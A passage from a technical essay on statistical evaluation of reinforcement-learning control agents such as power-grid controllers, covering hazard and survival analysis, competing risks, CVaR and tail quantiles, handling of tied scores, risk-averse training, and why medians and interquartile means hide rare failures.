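Ord also points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if the hazard of every single task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's scenarios have a weekly hazard of 5% and the other half 50%. The pooled hazard is 27.5% in the first week, about 21% in the second and about 15% in the third. It falls because the hard scenarios tend to end sooner, so a growing share of the remaining episodes are easy ones, and not because the agent has improved. An operator who supervised only the first week because of this decline would leave the remaining hard scenarios unsupervised while their weekly hazard was still 50%.

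The scenarios in the distillation study differed in difficulty. In one, all the controllers failed at about the same time, while in another the agent that does nothing failed after about 500 steps, the neural controller after 3,700 and the tree after 4,800. This mixture should lower the hazard from week to week, as it seems to for the agent that does nothing, but the tree's hazard did not fall. Perhaps the risk within each scenario rises over time, for instance because the tree moves the grid into awkward layouts, and the two effects cancel. It could also be noise, since with 13 failures among 72 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the third-week hazard runs from about 11% to 28%.

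Running each scenario several times with different test seeds would help to separate these explanations, provided that something in the simulator is random. Another option is a regression for the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits one to language-model agents in episodes of at most 20 steps:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta$$

The term $\alpha_t$ lets the baseline risk differ from step to step, $X_i$ lists the conditions of episode $i$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly each condition is associated with a higher or lower hazard. In a grid test, the conditions could include the season, the level of demand and the presence of an adversary. The regression adjusts only for conditions that the evaluator recorded, so unrecorded differences between scenarios can still make the estimated hazard fall over time even if no individual episode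 becomes safer.

### What the median and the mean reward leave out

The tree's median survival time of 6,048 steps equals the cap. Any agent that completes more than half of its episodes has this median, however early the others fail. If all 41 failures had come in the first five minutes, the median would still be 6,048, while the restricted mean would fall to about 3,570. The published median therefore shows only that fewer than 50 episodes failed.

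The tree's mean reward was 23% higher than the neural controller's, but its lowest reward in the 100 episodes was only 1% higher, at 596 compared with 590. Reward in this study roughly tracks the number of steps survived, because mean reward divided by mean survival is between 1.15 and 1.18 for all three agents. The gain in reward therefore mostly reflects the 22% gain in survival and should not count as separate evidence. The same ratio suggests that each controller's worst episode lasted about 500 steps, less than two days, so distillation apparently lengthened many episodes without improving the worst one.

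The tree's standard deviation of reward is 9.5% lower, which Dmitruka and Freivalds take as a sign of more consistent behaviour. Part of the drop may come from the cap, because twenty-two more episodes end at exactly the same step. That can narrow the spread even if the early failures happen as early as before.

### Causes of failure

An agent's developers also need to know what ended the failed episodes. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected 39,635 failures on the 118-substation grid, with an adversary. They ran each of three agents on 1,662 week-long scenarios with ten test seeds. The first agent does nothing. The second, the Senior agent, reconfigures single substations when a line reaches 95% of its limit. The third, the Topology agent, also looks for a better overall layout once a line passes 85%.

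For each failure, Lehna and colleagues compared the grid one step before the collapse with the grid at the start of the episode. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without preset categories, sorted the failures into five types. Each agent made 16,620 runs, so the failure counts can be converted into shares of all runs.

| Outcome of the run | Does nothing | Senior agent | Topology agent |
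|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected power lines | 55.5% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Changed topology | 9.5% | 43.3% | 40.2% |
| Decreased load | 26.1% | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Increased flow on power lines | 6.9% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Increased generation | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Completed the week | 0.9% | 29.6% | 31.0% |

The labels describe the state of the grid just before it failed and do not establish a cause. The algorithm also has to assign every failure to a group. The agent that does nothing never reconfigures a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures were assigned to the "changed topology" group.

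When an active agent took over, failures from disconnected lines fell from more than half of all runs to less than a tenth, while topology failures rose from under 10% to over 40%. An agent that prevents a collapse from overloaded lines on the first day leaves more chances for a bad layout to cause one on the third, which could explain some of the rise. The timing fits this explanation, since the topology failures had the longest median survival, 496 steps or about 41 hours. But the agents' own switching may well have caused some of these failures, because on average five or six substations had changed since the start. Replaying the same runs with less switching allowed would help to show how much each explanation contributes.

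Statisticians split the hazard by cause to deal with this. If $h_{r,j}$ is the probability of failing from cause $r$ in interval $j$, given survival to its start, then the hazards for all causes add up to the overall hazard, as *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks* states. The probability of having failed from cause $r$ by the end of interval $k$, called the cumulative incidence, is

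$$F_r(t_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{r,j}\, S(t_{j-1})$$

where $S$ is the probability of having avoided every kind of failure so far. The percentages in the table are cumulative incidences at one week.

A common mistake is to draw a Kaplan–Meier curve for one cause of failure and treat failures from all other causes as censored. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail from overloads in the first week, and 30 of the remaining 60 fail from bad layouts in the second. If the overload failures are censored, the estimated probability of a layout failure is 30/60, or 50%, although only 30 of the 100 runs failed that way. Satagopan and colleagues explain that this censoring is informative, since a run that has already failed is no longer at risk. The 50% estimate would be correct only for a hypothetical agent that never failed from overloads but was otherwise unchanged.

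The grid study's survival times cover only failed runs, so quoting them as overall survival times understates how long the agents last. A quarter of the failures came within 147 steps (12 hours), half within 407 (34 hours) and three quarters within 804 (67 hours), with a mean of 540. These figures pool three agents, and the agent that does nothing accounted for 42% of the failures. They exclude about 10,200 runs that completed the week. Including those runs at 2,016 steps each gives a restricted mean of about 843 steps, compared with 540 for the failed runs alone.

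Survival times of failed runs are a poor basis for comparing agents. In the distillation study, the tree's failed episodes lasted only 8% longer on average than the neural controller's (2,829 steps versus 2,613), although the tree had a third fewer failures. The average can even fall when an agent improves. If an agent fails on the first day in ten runs and on the sixth day in another ten, an update that prevents all the late failures halves the number of failures but lowers the average time to failure from 3.5 days to one.

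One cause of failure deserves separate treatment because no agent could do much about it. The adversary often disconnected a line between two particular substations, which overloaded the remaining supply route and collapsed the grid in less than three steps. Lehna and colleagues linked this attack to 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, and call it a design error in the test environment. It ended about 8% of each agent's runs (1,367, 1,312 and 1,378 for the three agents), so even an excellent agent with the same set of actions would probably have stayed well short of a 100% completion rate. They suggest that agents may need the option of cutting off some demand, which would turn a collapse into a smaller, deliberate outage.

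They also trained models to predict failures from the current state of the grid, in effect estimating a hazard that changes over time. The best model predicted with 87% accuracy whether a state would lead to failure within 25 minutes. However, half of the test cases were failures, which would be far rarer in operation. If 1% of the states checked preceded a failure and the model were 87% accurate on both kinds of state, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

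### Dangerous episodes that end well

Survival time records when an episode ended but not how bad the failure was. A power cut at one substation can end an episode just as a collapse of the whole network does. Reporting the amount of unmet demand would distinguish the two. Survival time also leaves out cost, which matters most for agents that can adjust generators, since they might survive extra days by making expensive adjustments.

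For a safety case, the more serious gap is that survival time does not show how close the agent came to failure in the episodes it survived. In one scenario, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Because the simulator tolerates short overloads, this episode is one of the 59 successes and looks the same in the survival curve as one in which no line came near its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the spike as a reduced safety margin. On a real grid, a fault elsewhere during those minutes might have started a cascade.

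An average violation rate would barely register such a moment. If some line is overloaded in 20 of the 2,016 steps of a week, the rate is 1%, whether the overloads are spread evenly or packed into two hours. A moving window tells them apart. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, defines peak risk as the highest violation rate in any window of $W$ steps:

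$$\text{PeakRisk} = \max_t \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the agent breaks a safety rule at step $i$ and 0 otherwise. With a two-hour window of 24 steps, the peak is 20/24, or 83%, for the packed overloads and 1/24, or 4%, for the evenly spread ones. A longer run has more windows and so more chances of a high peak, which puts agents that survive longer at a disadvantage. A fair comparison uses only the period that both agents survived.

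Violations may also cluster after a change in conditions, before the agent has adjusted. To measure this, Tomashevskiy averages the violation rate over the $L$ steps that follow each of $K$ changes, which occur at times $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$:

$$\text{EarlyViol} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=\tau_k}^{\tau_k+L-1} v_t$$

The experiments used a simulated car merging onto a motorway while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic changed. The methods ranked differently depending on the measure. A safety filter that replaced risky actions had the lowest peak risk, 3.4%, compared with 8.4% for an unprotected agent. Combining the filter with a change to the training reward gave the lowest rate after traffic changes, 4.4% against 6.9%, but a higher peak risk than the filter alone.

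These numbers are questionable, though. Both measures used 1,000-step windows, so the peak rate cannot be lower than the average rate in the windows that follow a change. Yet the reported peak for the filter alone, 3.4%, is below its rate after changes, 5.1%. Under the stated definitions, the two figures can't come from the same runs. Traffic conditions also had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each window contained about 500 further changes. The unprotected agent's violation rate was practically the same in the first 1,000 steps after a change (6.9%) as it was 3,000 to 5,000 steps later (7.0%).

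The idea is still sound if the window is shorter than the usual gap between changes. The adversary in Omnes et al. attacks once a day for four hours, so a 48-step window starting with each attack would rarely include a second attack. An evaluator could compare overloads in those windows with overloads during the rest of the day.

A stricter approach is to give no credit for any episode in which the agent breaks a safety rule. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that act as copilots in simulated emergencies on two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and operate switches, and the goals and rules come from the aircraft's handbook. One rule forbids opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out. An episode counts as a success only if the model meets every goal and never breaks a rule. Putting a switch back later does not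 cancel the violation.

Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks, with 259 safety constraints in total. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its episodes. Requiring models to obey the constraints lowered the overall success rate from 39.7% to 39.0%, because the model completed the task but broke a rule in only 20 of the 1,604 failures among 2,628 episodes. The other 276 of the 296 unsafe episodes were also incomplete.

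The combined score can hide differences in safety because it counts both harmless omissions and dangerous actions as failures. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max had almost equal success rates, 59.4% and 58.9%, but Gemini-3.5-flash broke a rule in about 0.5% of its episodes and qwen3.7-max in 9.6%. Yuan and colleagues make this difference visible by also reporting the shares of episodes that were successful, safe but incomplete, and unsafe.

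On a power grid, a similar rule could disqualify any episode in which a line exceeds 120% of its limit. The tree would lose at least one of its 59 completions, but the full number is unknown because Dmitruka and Freivalds plot line loadings for only three scenarios. The result would also depend heavily on the threshold, and a pass-or-fail score would not show when the overload happened. An evaluator can keep the timing by defining the event as the first blackout or the first line above 120%, whichever comes sooner, and plotting a second survival curve alongside the one for blackouts. The gap between the curves at any time is the share of episodes that are still running but have already had a line above 120%.

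## Measuring the worst outcomes: lower quantiles and conditional value at risk

A rule that disqualifies every unsafe episode treats a brief overload the same as a national blackout. An operator who plans for bad weeks also needs to know how severe they get. A lower quantile, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the lowest score in the test describe the low end of the score distribution.

### Definitions and estimates

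Let $X$ be the score of a randomly chosen episode and $\alpha$ the tail level, meaning the share of worst outcomes that the evaluator wants to examine, such as 5%. The lower quantile is the smallest score $x$ for which at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes score $x$ or less:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

Banks use the same quantity under the name value at risk. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to the tail level:

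$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du$$

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of a sample approaches CVaR, also called expected shortfall, as the sample grows. Finance papers usually reverse the sign so that a large number means a large loss, but here a low score is bad.

To estimate these quantities, sort the $n$ episode scores from lowest to highest, $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$. The observed minimum is $x_1$. The estimated quantile is the score at position $\alpha n$, rounded up to a whole number. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the estimated CVaR is the average of the lowest $\alpha n$ scores. Otherwise, let $m$ be its whole part and give the next score a fractional weight:

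$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_m + (\alpha n - m)\,x_{m+1}}{\alpha n}$$

With 50 episodes and a 5% tail, $\alpha n$ is 2.5, so CVaR averages the two worst scores at full weight and the third-worst at half weight. With 20 episodes or fewer, the 5% CVaR equals the minimum score.

Agent A scored 80 in all 100 test weeks, while agent B scored 84 in 95 weeks and 4 in the five that ended in a blackout.

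| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Minimum | 80 | 4 |
| 5% quantile | 80 | 4 |
| 5% CVaR | 80 | 4 |
| 10% quantile | 80 | 84 |
| 10% CVaR | 80 | 44 |

The 10% quantile does not reflect any of the five blackouts and ranks B above A. B's tenth-lowest score is an ordinary 84, and the quantile does not depend on the values of the nine scores ranked below it. The 10% CVaR averages five scores of 4 and five of 84, so the blackouts lower it to 44.

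Even when a quantile registers failures, it can miss how severe they are. If four of B's five blackouts scored −100 instead of 4, the 5% quantile would still be 4, but the 5% CVaR would fall to −79.2. CVaR has a milder form of this weakness because it is an average too. One week at −76 and four at 24 would also give a 5% CVaR of 4, although most operators would not consider that tail equivalent to B's. Neither measure depends on how good the scores above the tail are.

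The minimum shows the worst week of the test but not how common such weeks are. B's minimum would be 4 whether it had one blackout or fifty. Adding episodes can lower the minimum but never raise it, so comparing the minimum of a 100-episode test with that of a 1,000-episode test favours the agent with the shorter test.

Quantiles can also be unstable. Suppose B's long-run failure rate is exactly 5%. A new test of 100 weeks has about a 56% chance of including at least five blackouts, in which case the 5% quantile is 4. Otherwise it is 84. Acerbi and Tasche show that in such a case the usual quantile estimate does not converge as the test gets longer, but the average of the worst outcomes does. CVaR also changes more gradually from one test to the next. B's 5% CVaR is 20 with four blackouts and 36 with three.

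When a company runs several systems, adding up their separate quantiles can also understate the combined loss. Acerbi and Tasche illustrate this with two risky bonds, but it also applies to two regional grids. Suppose a blackout is a loss of 80 points and each grid has one in 3% of weeks, never in the same week as the other. The 5% quantile is then a loss of zero for each grid. But the company has a blackout in 6% of weeks, so the 5% quantile for both grids together is a loss of 80. Each grid's CVaR at the same level is a loss of 48 (80 × 3/5), and the total of 96 is an upper bound on the combined CVaR of 80. The sum of the separate CVaRs is always such a bound, which is one of the properties that make CVaR a "coherent" risk measure.

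### Tied scores

Many papers define CVaR as a conditional expectation, the average of all scores at or below the quantile:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le q_\alpha]$$

Chan and colleagues use this formula, as does *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training agents to avoid bad outcomes. The formula is correct when scores vary continuously and ties have zero probability. With ties, its result can be far off. B's 10% quantile is 84, and all 100 of its episodes score 84 or less, so the formula averages every episode and returns 80, the ordinary mean.

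The formula's result also jumps when the tail level changes slightly. For B, it gives 4 at the 5% level and 80 at 5.1%. Under the general definition, CVaR rises only from 4 to about 5.6.

Replacing "at or below" with "below" does not solve the problem. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), a paper on a fast-driving robot car, prints the definition with "below". At the 10% level, this version averages only B's blackouts and gives 4, as it would for an agent with one blackout in a thousand weeks. It is undefined for A, because no episode scores below 80. The paper's algorithm avoids the problem by cutting off the cumulative distribution at the tail level, which would give the correct 44 for B.

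The correct calculation includes only as many of the tied episodes as fit into the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as a measure that "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile. For B at the 10% level, the tail includes only five of the 95 ordinary weeks, which gives the 44 in the table. A batch of test episodes is both a set of scenarios and a finite sample, and the abstract of *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* explains that discrete distributions deserve this care because models based on scenarios and finite samples are common in practice.

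Survival times have such ties whenever several episodes reach the horizon. In the three-week grid test of the distilled decision tree, 59 of the 100 episodes reached the horizon of 6,048 steps. The worst half consists of the 41 failures and nine of the completed runs, which gives a 50% CVaR of about 3,408 steps. The conditional formula gives 4,728 steps, the mean of the whole test.

A 50% tail is unusually wide, but the same problem occurs at ordinary levels when the agent is more reliable. If an agent fails immediately in two of 100 one-week episodes and completes the others, its 5% CVaR is about 1,210 steps, but the conditional formula gives 1,976, close to the maximum of 2,016. An evaluator can check a software package by using it to compute the 10% CVaR of B's 100 scores. If the result is 80, the package uses the conditional formula.

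Apart from creating ties, a horizon affects the lower tail of survival times less than the mean. If at least 5% of episodes fail before the horizon, the 5% CVaR of survival time averages only failure times, which are known exactly. Extending the horizon would change the restricted mean but not the CVaR.

### Choosing the tail level

B's CVaR is 4 at any tail level up to 5%. Wider tails also include runs without blackouts, so CVaR rises to 44 at 10%, 64 at 20% and 80 at 100%, where it equals the mean. A tail much wider than the failure rate therefore gives failures less weight in the average.

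When all failures receive the same score, a narrow tail can also hide differences in how often agents fail. An agent that blacks out the grid in half of its weeks, scoring 4 each time, has the same 5% CVaR as B. CVaR should therefore accompany the failure rate, not replace it. It adds the most information when failures differ in severity, for instance when the outcome is the amount of unmet demand. When higher values are worse, as with unmet demand or cost, the evaluator averages the upper end of the distribution.

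An operator can start by choosing a tail level that matches the frequency of the events they must prepare for. Someone who plans for the worst week of the year would choose about 2% for one-week episodes. The test then needs enough episodes for a reasonable number to fall in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues describe levels between 1% and 5% as common in training, while Tetteh and Fleming used the worst 10% when testing simulated robots.

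International standards set the level for banks. According to Wang, in *Expected Shortfall*, the Basel Committee, which writes these standards, decided in January 2016 to replace the 99% value at risk with the 97.5% expected shortfall as the standard measure of market risk. Both percentages count from the best outcome, so the new measure averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, with the old one 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the new one 2.34. The new measure is stricter for portfolios with rare, very large losses.

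Research on control agents also uses both ways of counting. Stachowicz and Levine write 0.9 for the worst 10%, whereas Greenberg and colleagues write 0.05 for the worst 5%. Writing "the average of the worst 5% of episodes" avoids the confusion.

Evaluators should fix the level before the test so that they cannot pick a favourable one afterwards. Otherwise, B's developer could look at the results, choose the 10% quantile and truthfully report that B beats A by 84 to 80. Chan and colleagues warn about such "researcher degrees of freedom", settings that people can adjust until a result looks good, and designed their measures to have few of them. Evaluators should also choose the outcome, the number of episodes and the treatment of ties in advance. Publishing all the scores is a further safeguard because readers can then calculate the CVaR at any level.

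### A systematic scheme for spread and risk

Chan and colleagues made CVaR part of a general scheme for reinforcement learning. They measure spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and risk with CVaR. They apply both measures to each of the three kinds of variation they distinguish.

| Source of variation | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | IQR in a moving window, after removing the trend | CVaR of changes between evaluations, and CVaR of drawdown |
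| Different training runs | IQR across runs, after smoothing | CVaR of final performance |
| Rollouts of a fixed policy | IQR across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

Performance should rise during training, so a plain measure of spread would penalise an algorithm for learning. Chan and colleagues therefore use the change from one evaluation to the next. The CVaR of these changes measures how large the worst sudden drops are.

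Several small drops in a row can add up to a large loss. To detect this, they borrow a measure from finance, the drawdown, which is the gap between the current performance and the best so far:

$$\text{Drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t \le T} R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the performance at evaluation $t$. Suppose an agent scores 50, 70, 65, 60, 55 and 72 in successive evaluations. No single drop exceeds 5 points, but the drawdown reaches −15 at the fifth evaluation. Both measures matter to an operator whose agent continues to learn in service. A fair comparison of drawdowns requires testing each agent equally often, because infrequent tests can miss a peak or a trough.

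Chan and colleagues tried the scheme on two groups of algorithms. The first group, REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC, controlled simulated bodies such as a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a swimmer. On each task, each algorithm had 30 training runs of two million steps, with an evaluation every 1,000 steps. The researchers then ran the final policy from each run for 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. The second group, DQN, C51, IQN and a version of Rainbow, learned to play 60 Atari video games, with five training runs per game of about 200 million frames each.

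They ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks, since scores from different tasks are not comparable. They also divided each reliability measure by a measure of the algorithm's performance, because variation tends to grow with the size of the scores.

The algorithms with the best median performance were often not the most reliable. SAC and TD3 were roughly tied for the highest median performance on the robot tasks, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on spread and risk across rollouts. On the Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many reliability measures.

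For someone deploying a finished policy, the poor results of SAC and TD3 across rollouts are the most relevant. A developer who selected an algorithm by median performance would have chosen one of these two, and could have learned little from how smoothly it trained about how consistently the final policy would behave. The ranking of the algorithms also changed between tasks, so a ranking from robot tasks is weak evidence about how they would compare on a power grid. For example, SAC usually varied less than the others across training runs, but it varied slightly more on the running robot.

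Average ranks are of limited use in a safety case because they do not show how far apart the agents are. An agent can rank first for risk and still have an unacceptable CVaR. Tail estimates also depend on the number of runs. With five training runs, any tail level up to 20% uses only the worst run, and with 30 rollouts, a 5% tail contains one and a half episodes.

### Agents trained to avoid bad outcomes

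CVaR can also serve as a training objective. The algorithm then tries to raise the average return of the worst episodes instead of the average across all episodes. Only testing the finished policy can show whether it succeeded.

Greenberg and colleagues show how such training can fail. In one of their tasks, an agent earns 16 points for crossing a maze and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path passes a guard post. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. Across all episodes, the deduction averages only 6.4 points, so the short path has the higher expected return. In the worst 5% of episodes, however, the deduction averages about 76 points, so the longer path is better.

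A standard method for CVaR training, GCVaR, did not learn to take the long path. It ran 400 episodes per training step and learned only from the worst 20. Up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long path, but these ended well, so they were never among the worst 20. In most training steps, none of the worst 20 reached the guard or the target, and all had the same return of −32. Because the returns were identical, the algorithm could not determine which actions to make more likely. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

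The paper's own method, CeSoR, makes two changes to training. It starts with a tail level of 100%, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers it so that the agent learns from successful episodes first. It also runs more episodes under harsh conditions, such as frequent guards and high tolls, and adjusts their weights to correct for the oversampling. CeSoR learned the long path, but versions with only one of the changes did not.

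The driving task in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* is closer to a safety test. A simulated car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The lead car makes 20 random decisions per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of hard braking, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of test episodes by 28% compared with the baselines, and it avoided the rare accidents that occurred with an agent trained for average performance. GCVaR, which was trained to optimize CVaR, had a worse 1% CVaR than the agent trained for average performance. A developer's description of an agent as "risk-averse" therefore can't replace measurements of its worst outcomes.

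Stachowicz and Levine evaluated RACER, which trains a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground, by counting failures during training and recording the final speed. On the real car, RACER had two failures and SAC, an ordinary algorithm, had four. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two of SAC's, and its final speed was about 14% higher. Counts this small could easily differ by chance. The simulations provide stronger evidence. On flat ground, RACER averaged 69 rollovers per training run across five runs, compared with 287 for SAC.

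Besides CVaR, RACER uses several neural networks to estimate what the agent does not yet know, and it gradually raises the car's speed limit. Rollovers rose to 108 without the speed limits and to 122 without the estimates of missing knowledge. These results show that the car crashed less while learning, but not how often the finished policy crashes or how bad its worst runs are. Measuring those would require separate test episodes with the policy held fixed.

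There are also theoretical reasons for caution, because a test measures the CVaR of whole episodes, but many training methods apply a risk measure separately at each decision. An agent that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes at three successive decisions is preparing for a run of bad luck with a probability of one in a thousand. Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR* that such methods often produce overly cautious policies. Lim and Malik show in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that a standard way of choosing actions may optimise neither the CVaR of whole episodes nor the step-by-step version.

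### Can an agent predict its own risk?

Lim and Malik studied distributional reinforcement learning methods, in which the agent predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. An evaluator could calculate the CVaR directly from these predictions, which would take much less computation than running thousands of episodes. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested whether the predictions are accurate enough for this.

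Prasad trained 33 agents with three algorithms (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. For selected game states, Prasad ran 2,000 continuations of the game after each of the two actions with the highest predicted average return. This gave a measured distribution of returns for each action to compare with the predicted one.

The audit concentrated on states where the predictions imply a trade-off between the two actions, so that a cautious player and a risk-neutral player might choose differently. Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distributions of the two returns. The size of the trade-off is

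$$\Delta = \int |F - G|\,dx - \left|\int (F - G)\,dx\right|$$

The first term is the total difference between the distributions, and the second is the difference between their averages. If one action always returns one point more than the other, both terms equal 1 and $\Delta$ is zero, because everyone would prefer the higher return. If one action returns 0.5 for certain and the other returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the averages are the same and $\Delta$ is 0.5.

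Prasad ranked the states by predicted $\Delta$ and examined the top 2%, where the agents predicted the largest trade-offs. The measured returns refuted 40% to 95% of these predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. The audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states in the main tests, which included lower-ranked ones. In some Breakout states, the agent predicted a wide range of outcomes even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations had the same return.

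The audit can detect real risk. In a control task with a visible choice between a safe payment and a gamble, it confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and the predictions closely followed the true risks. The algorithms can therefore learn about risk when it is large and easy to observe. In the simplified Atari games, the two actions rarely differed much in actual risk, so the results mainly show that the agents raised false alarms and provide less evidence about how often they would miss a real danger.

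Prasad also checked whether predicted CVaR helped to choose the safer of two actions, using top-ranked states where the two actions' measured CVaRs clearly differed. With a 10% tail, QR-DQN's CVaR predictions picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher predicted average. In Seaquest, the CVaR predictions were right 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the average. Prasad found no reliable way to tell from the predictions alone whether CVaR would be the better guide, as in Breakout, or the worse one, as in Seaquest.

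Training QR-DQN for CVaR did not make its predictions more trustworthy. The measured returns contradicted 88% to 98% of its strongest predictions. Combining five networks helped somewhat, especially in Asterix, but the predictions still had little relation to the true risks. These are small games, and a grid controller may have a different error rate. Still, the results are a good reason to calculate CVaR from test episode outcomes and to treat an agent's own estimate as a prediction that needs checking.

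Repeated runs from a saved state can also mislead if they reuse the same random events. Prasad's first audit copied the game's random number generator along with the game, so every continuation from a given state had the same outcome, and the audit wrongly classified every predicted risk as false. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with random events had become completely predictable. An evaluator who restarts a grid simulation from a saved state should set a new test seed for each repeat and check that the random events differ.

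## What medians and interquartile ranges show, and what they leave out

Lower quantiles and CVaR describe an agent's worst results. Many published studies instead report the median, the interquartile range (IQR) or the interquartile mean (IQM), which all describe the middle of the results. The IQR is the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and the IQM is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A few extreme values barely affect any of these measures, which is a weakness in a safety test, as it is for the median absolute deviation.

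### How many failures each measure can hide

The lowest results can get much worse without changing the median, even if they make up almost half of the total. The IQR and the IQM are unaffected in the same way by about the lowest quarter of results. The median and the IQM are both 80 for agent A and 84 for agent B, so agent B scores higher on both despite having five blackouts in 100 weeks. The IQR is zero for each agent, which makes them look equally consistent.

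The table shows what would happen if B had more blackouts and still scored 4 in those weeks and 84 in the others.

| Blackouts in 100 weeks | Mean | Median | IQM | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 24 | 64.8 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| 60 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 80 |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With 24 blackouts, B would cut off consumers in almost one week out of four, yet its median, IQM and IQR would be the same as if it never failed. The median stays at 84 until half of the weeks end in a blackout. The IQR jumps to 80 at 25 blackouts but returns to zero at 75, when both quartiles are 4, so an agent can have an IQR of zero whether it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

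Tied scores cause problems for the IQM, as they do for CVaR. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) defines the IQM as the average of all scores from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, including scores equal to either quartile. This definition works when all scores differ. But if B had 25 blackouts, its lower quartile would be 4 and its upper quartile 84, so the formula would average all 100 weeks and give 64. Dropping exactly 25 scores from each end would instead give 84.

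Survival times have the same problem, since many episodes end at the horizon. In the three-week grid test of the distilled decision tree, 59 of the 100 episodes reached it. The inclusive formula would average 76 episodes, including all 59 of those, while exact trimming would average 50, including 34 of those. A published IQM of survival times is hard to interpret unless the study explains how it treated ties.

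### Why researchers adopted the interquartile mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed the IQM for a different purpose, which was to compare training algorithms across many tasks using only a few training runs. Three to ten runs per task are common because training takes so much computation. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

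Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. A few games can then dominate the mean. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. By contrast, an algorithm can score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering its median across games. The median also varies a lot from one small set of runs to the next. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise that averages the middle half of the scores from all games and runs combined.

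To test these measures, Agarwal and colleagues used the Atari 100k benchmark, in which an agent has 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game. They repeatedly drew small random samples of these runs to see what they would have reported with only three, five or ten runs.

The medians were unreliable. Published results had put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggested the reverse. In another test, the researchers compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by 10%. It took about 100 runs to detect the difference reliably with the median, and even a 25% increase took 25 runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer runs and was less biased in small samples. With three runs, SPR's expected median differed from its 100-run value by 0.05, while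 its expected IQM differed by 0.006.

Trimming makes sense for finding out whether a new algorithm usually learns better than an old one, because a single lucky game or failed run shouldn't decide the comparison. Researchers still use the IQM for this. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an IQM of 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF on the same 26 games, compared with 0.84 for BBF. It doesn't use the mean because easy games such as *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* would inflate the mean. Typical performance can also matter to a developer who can train several policies, test them all and discard the bad ones, since a failed training run then wastes only computing time.

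An operator can't discard a bad week in the same way. In the Atari study, each score was the average return of 100 test episodes, so individual bad episodes had been averaged away before anyone calculated an IQM. Agents A and B would each have contributed a single score of 80, and no statistic based on those scores could have distinguished them.

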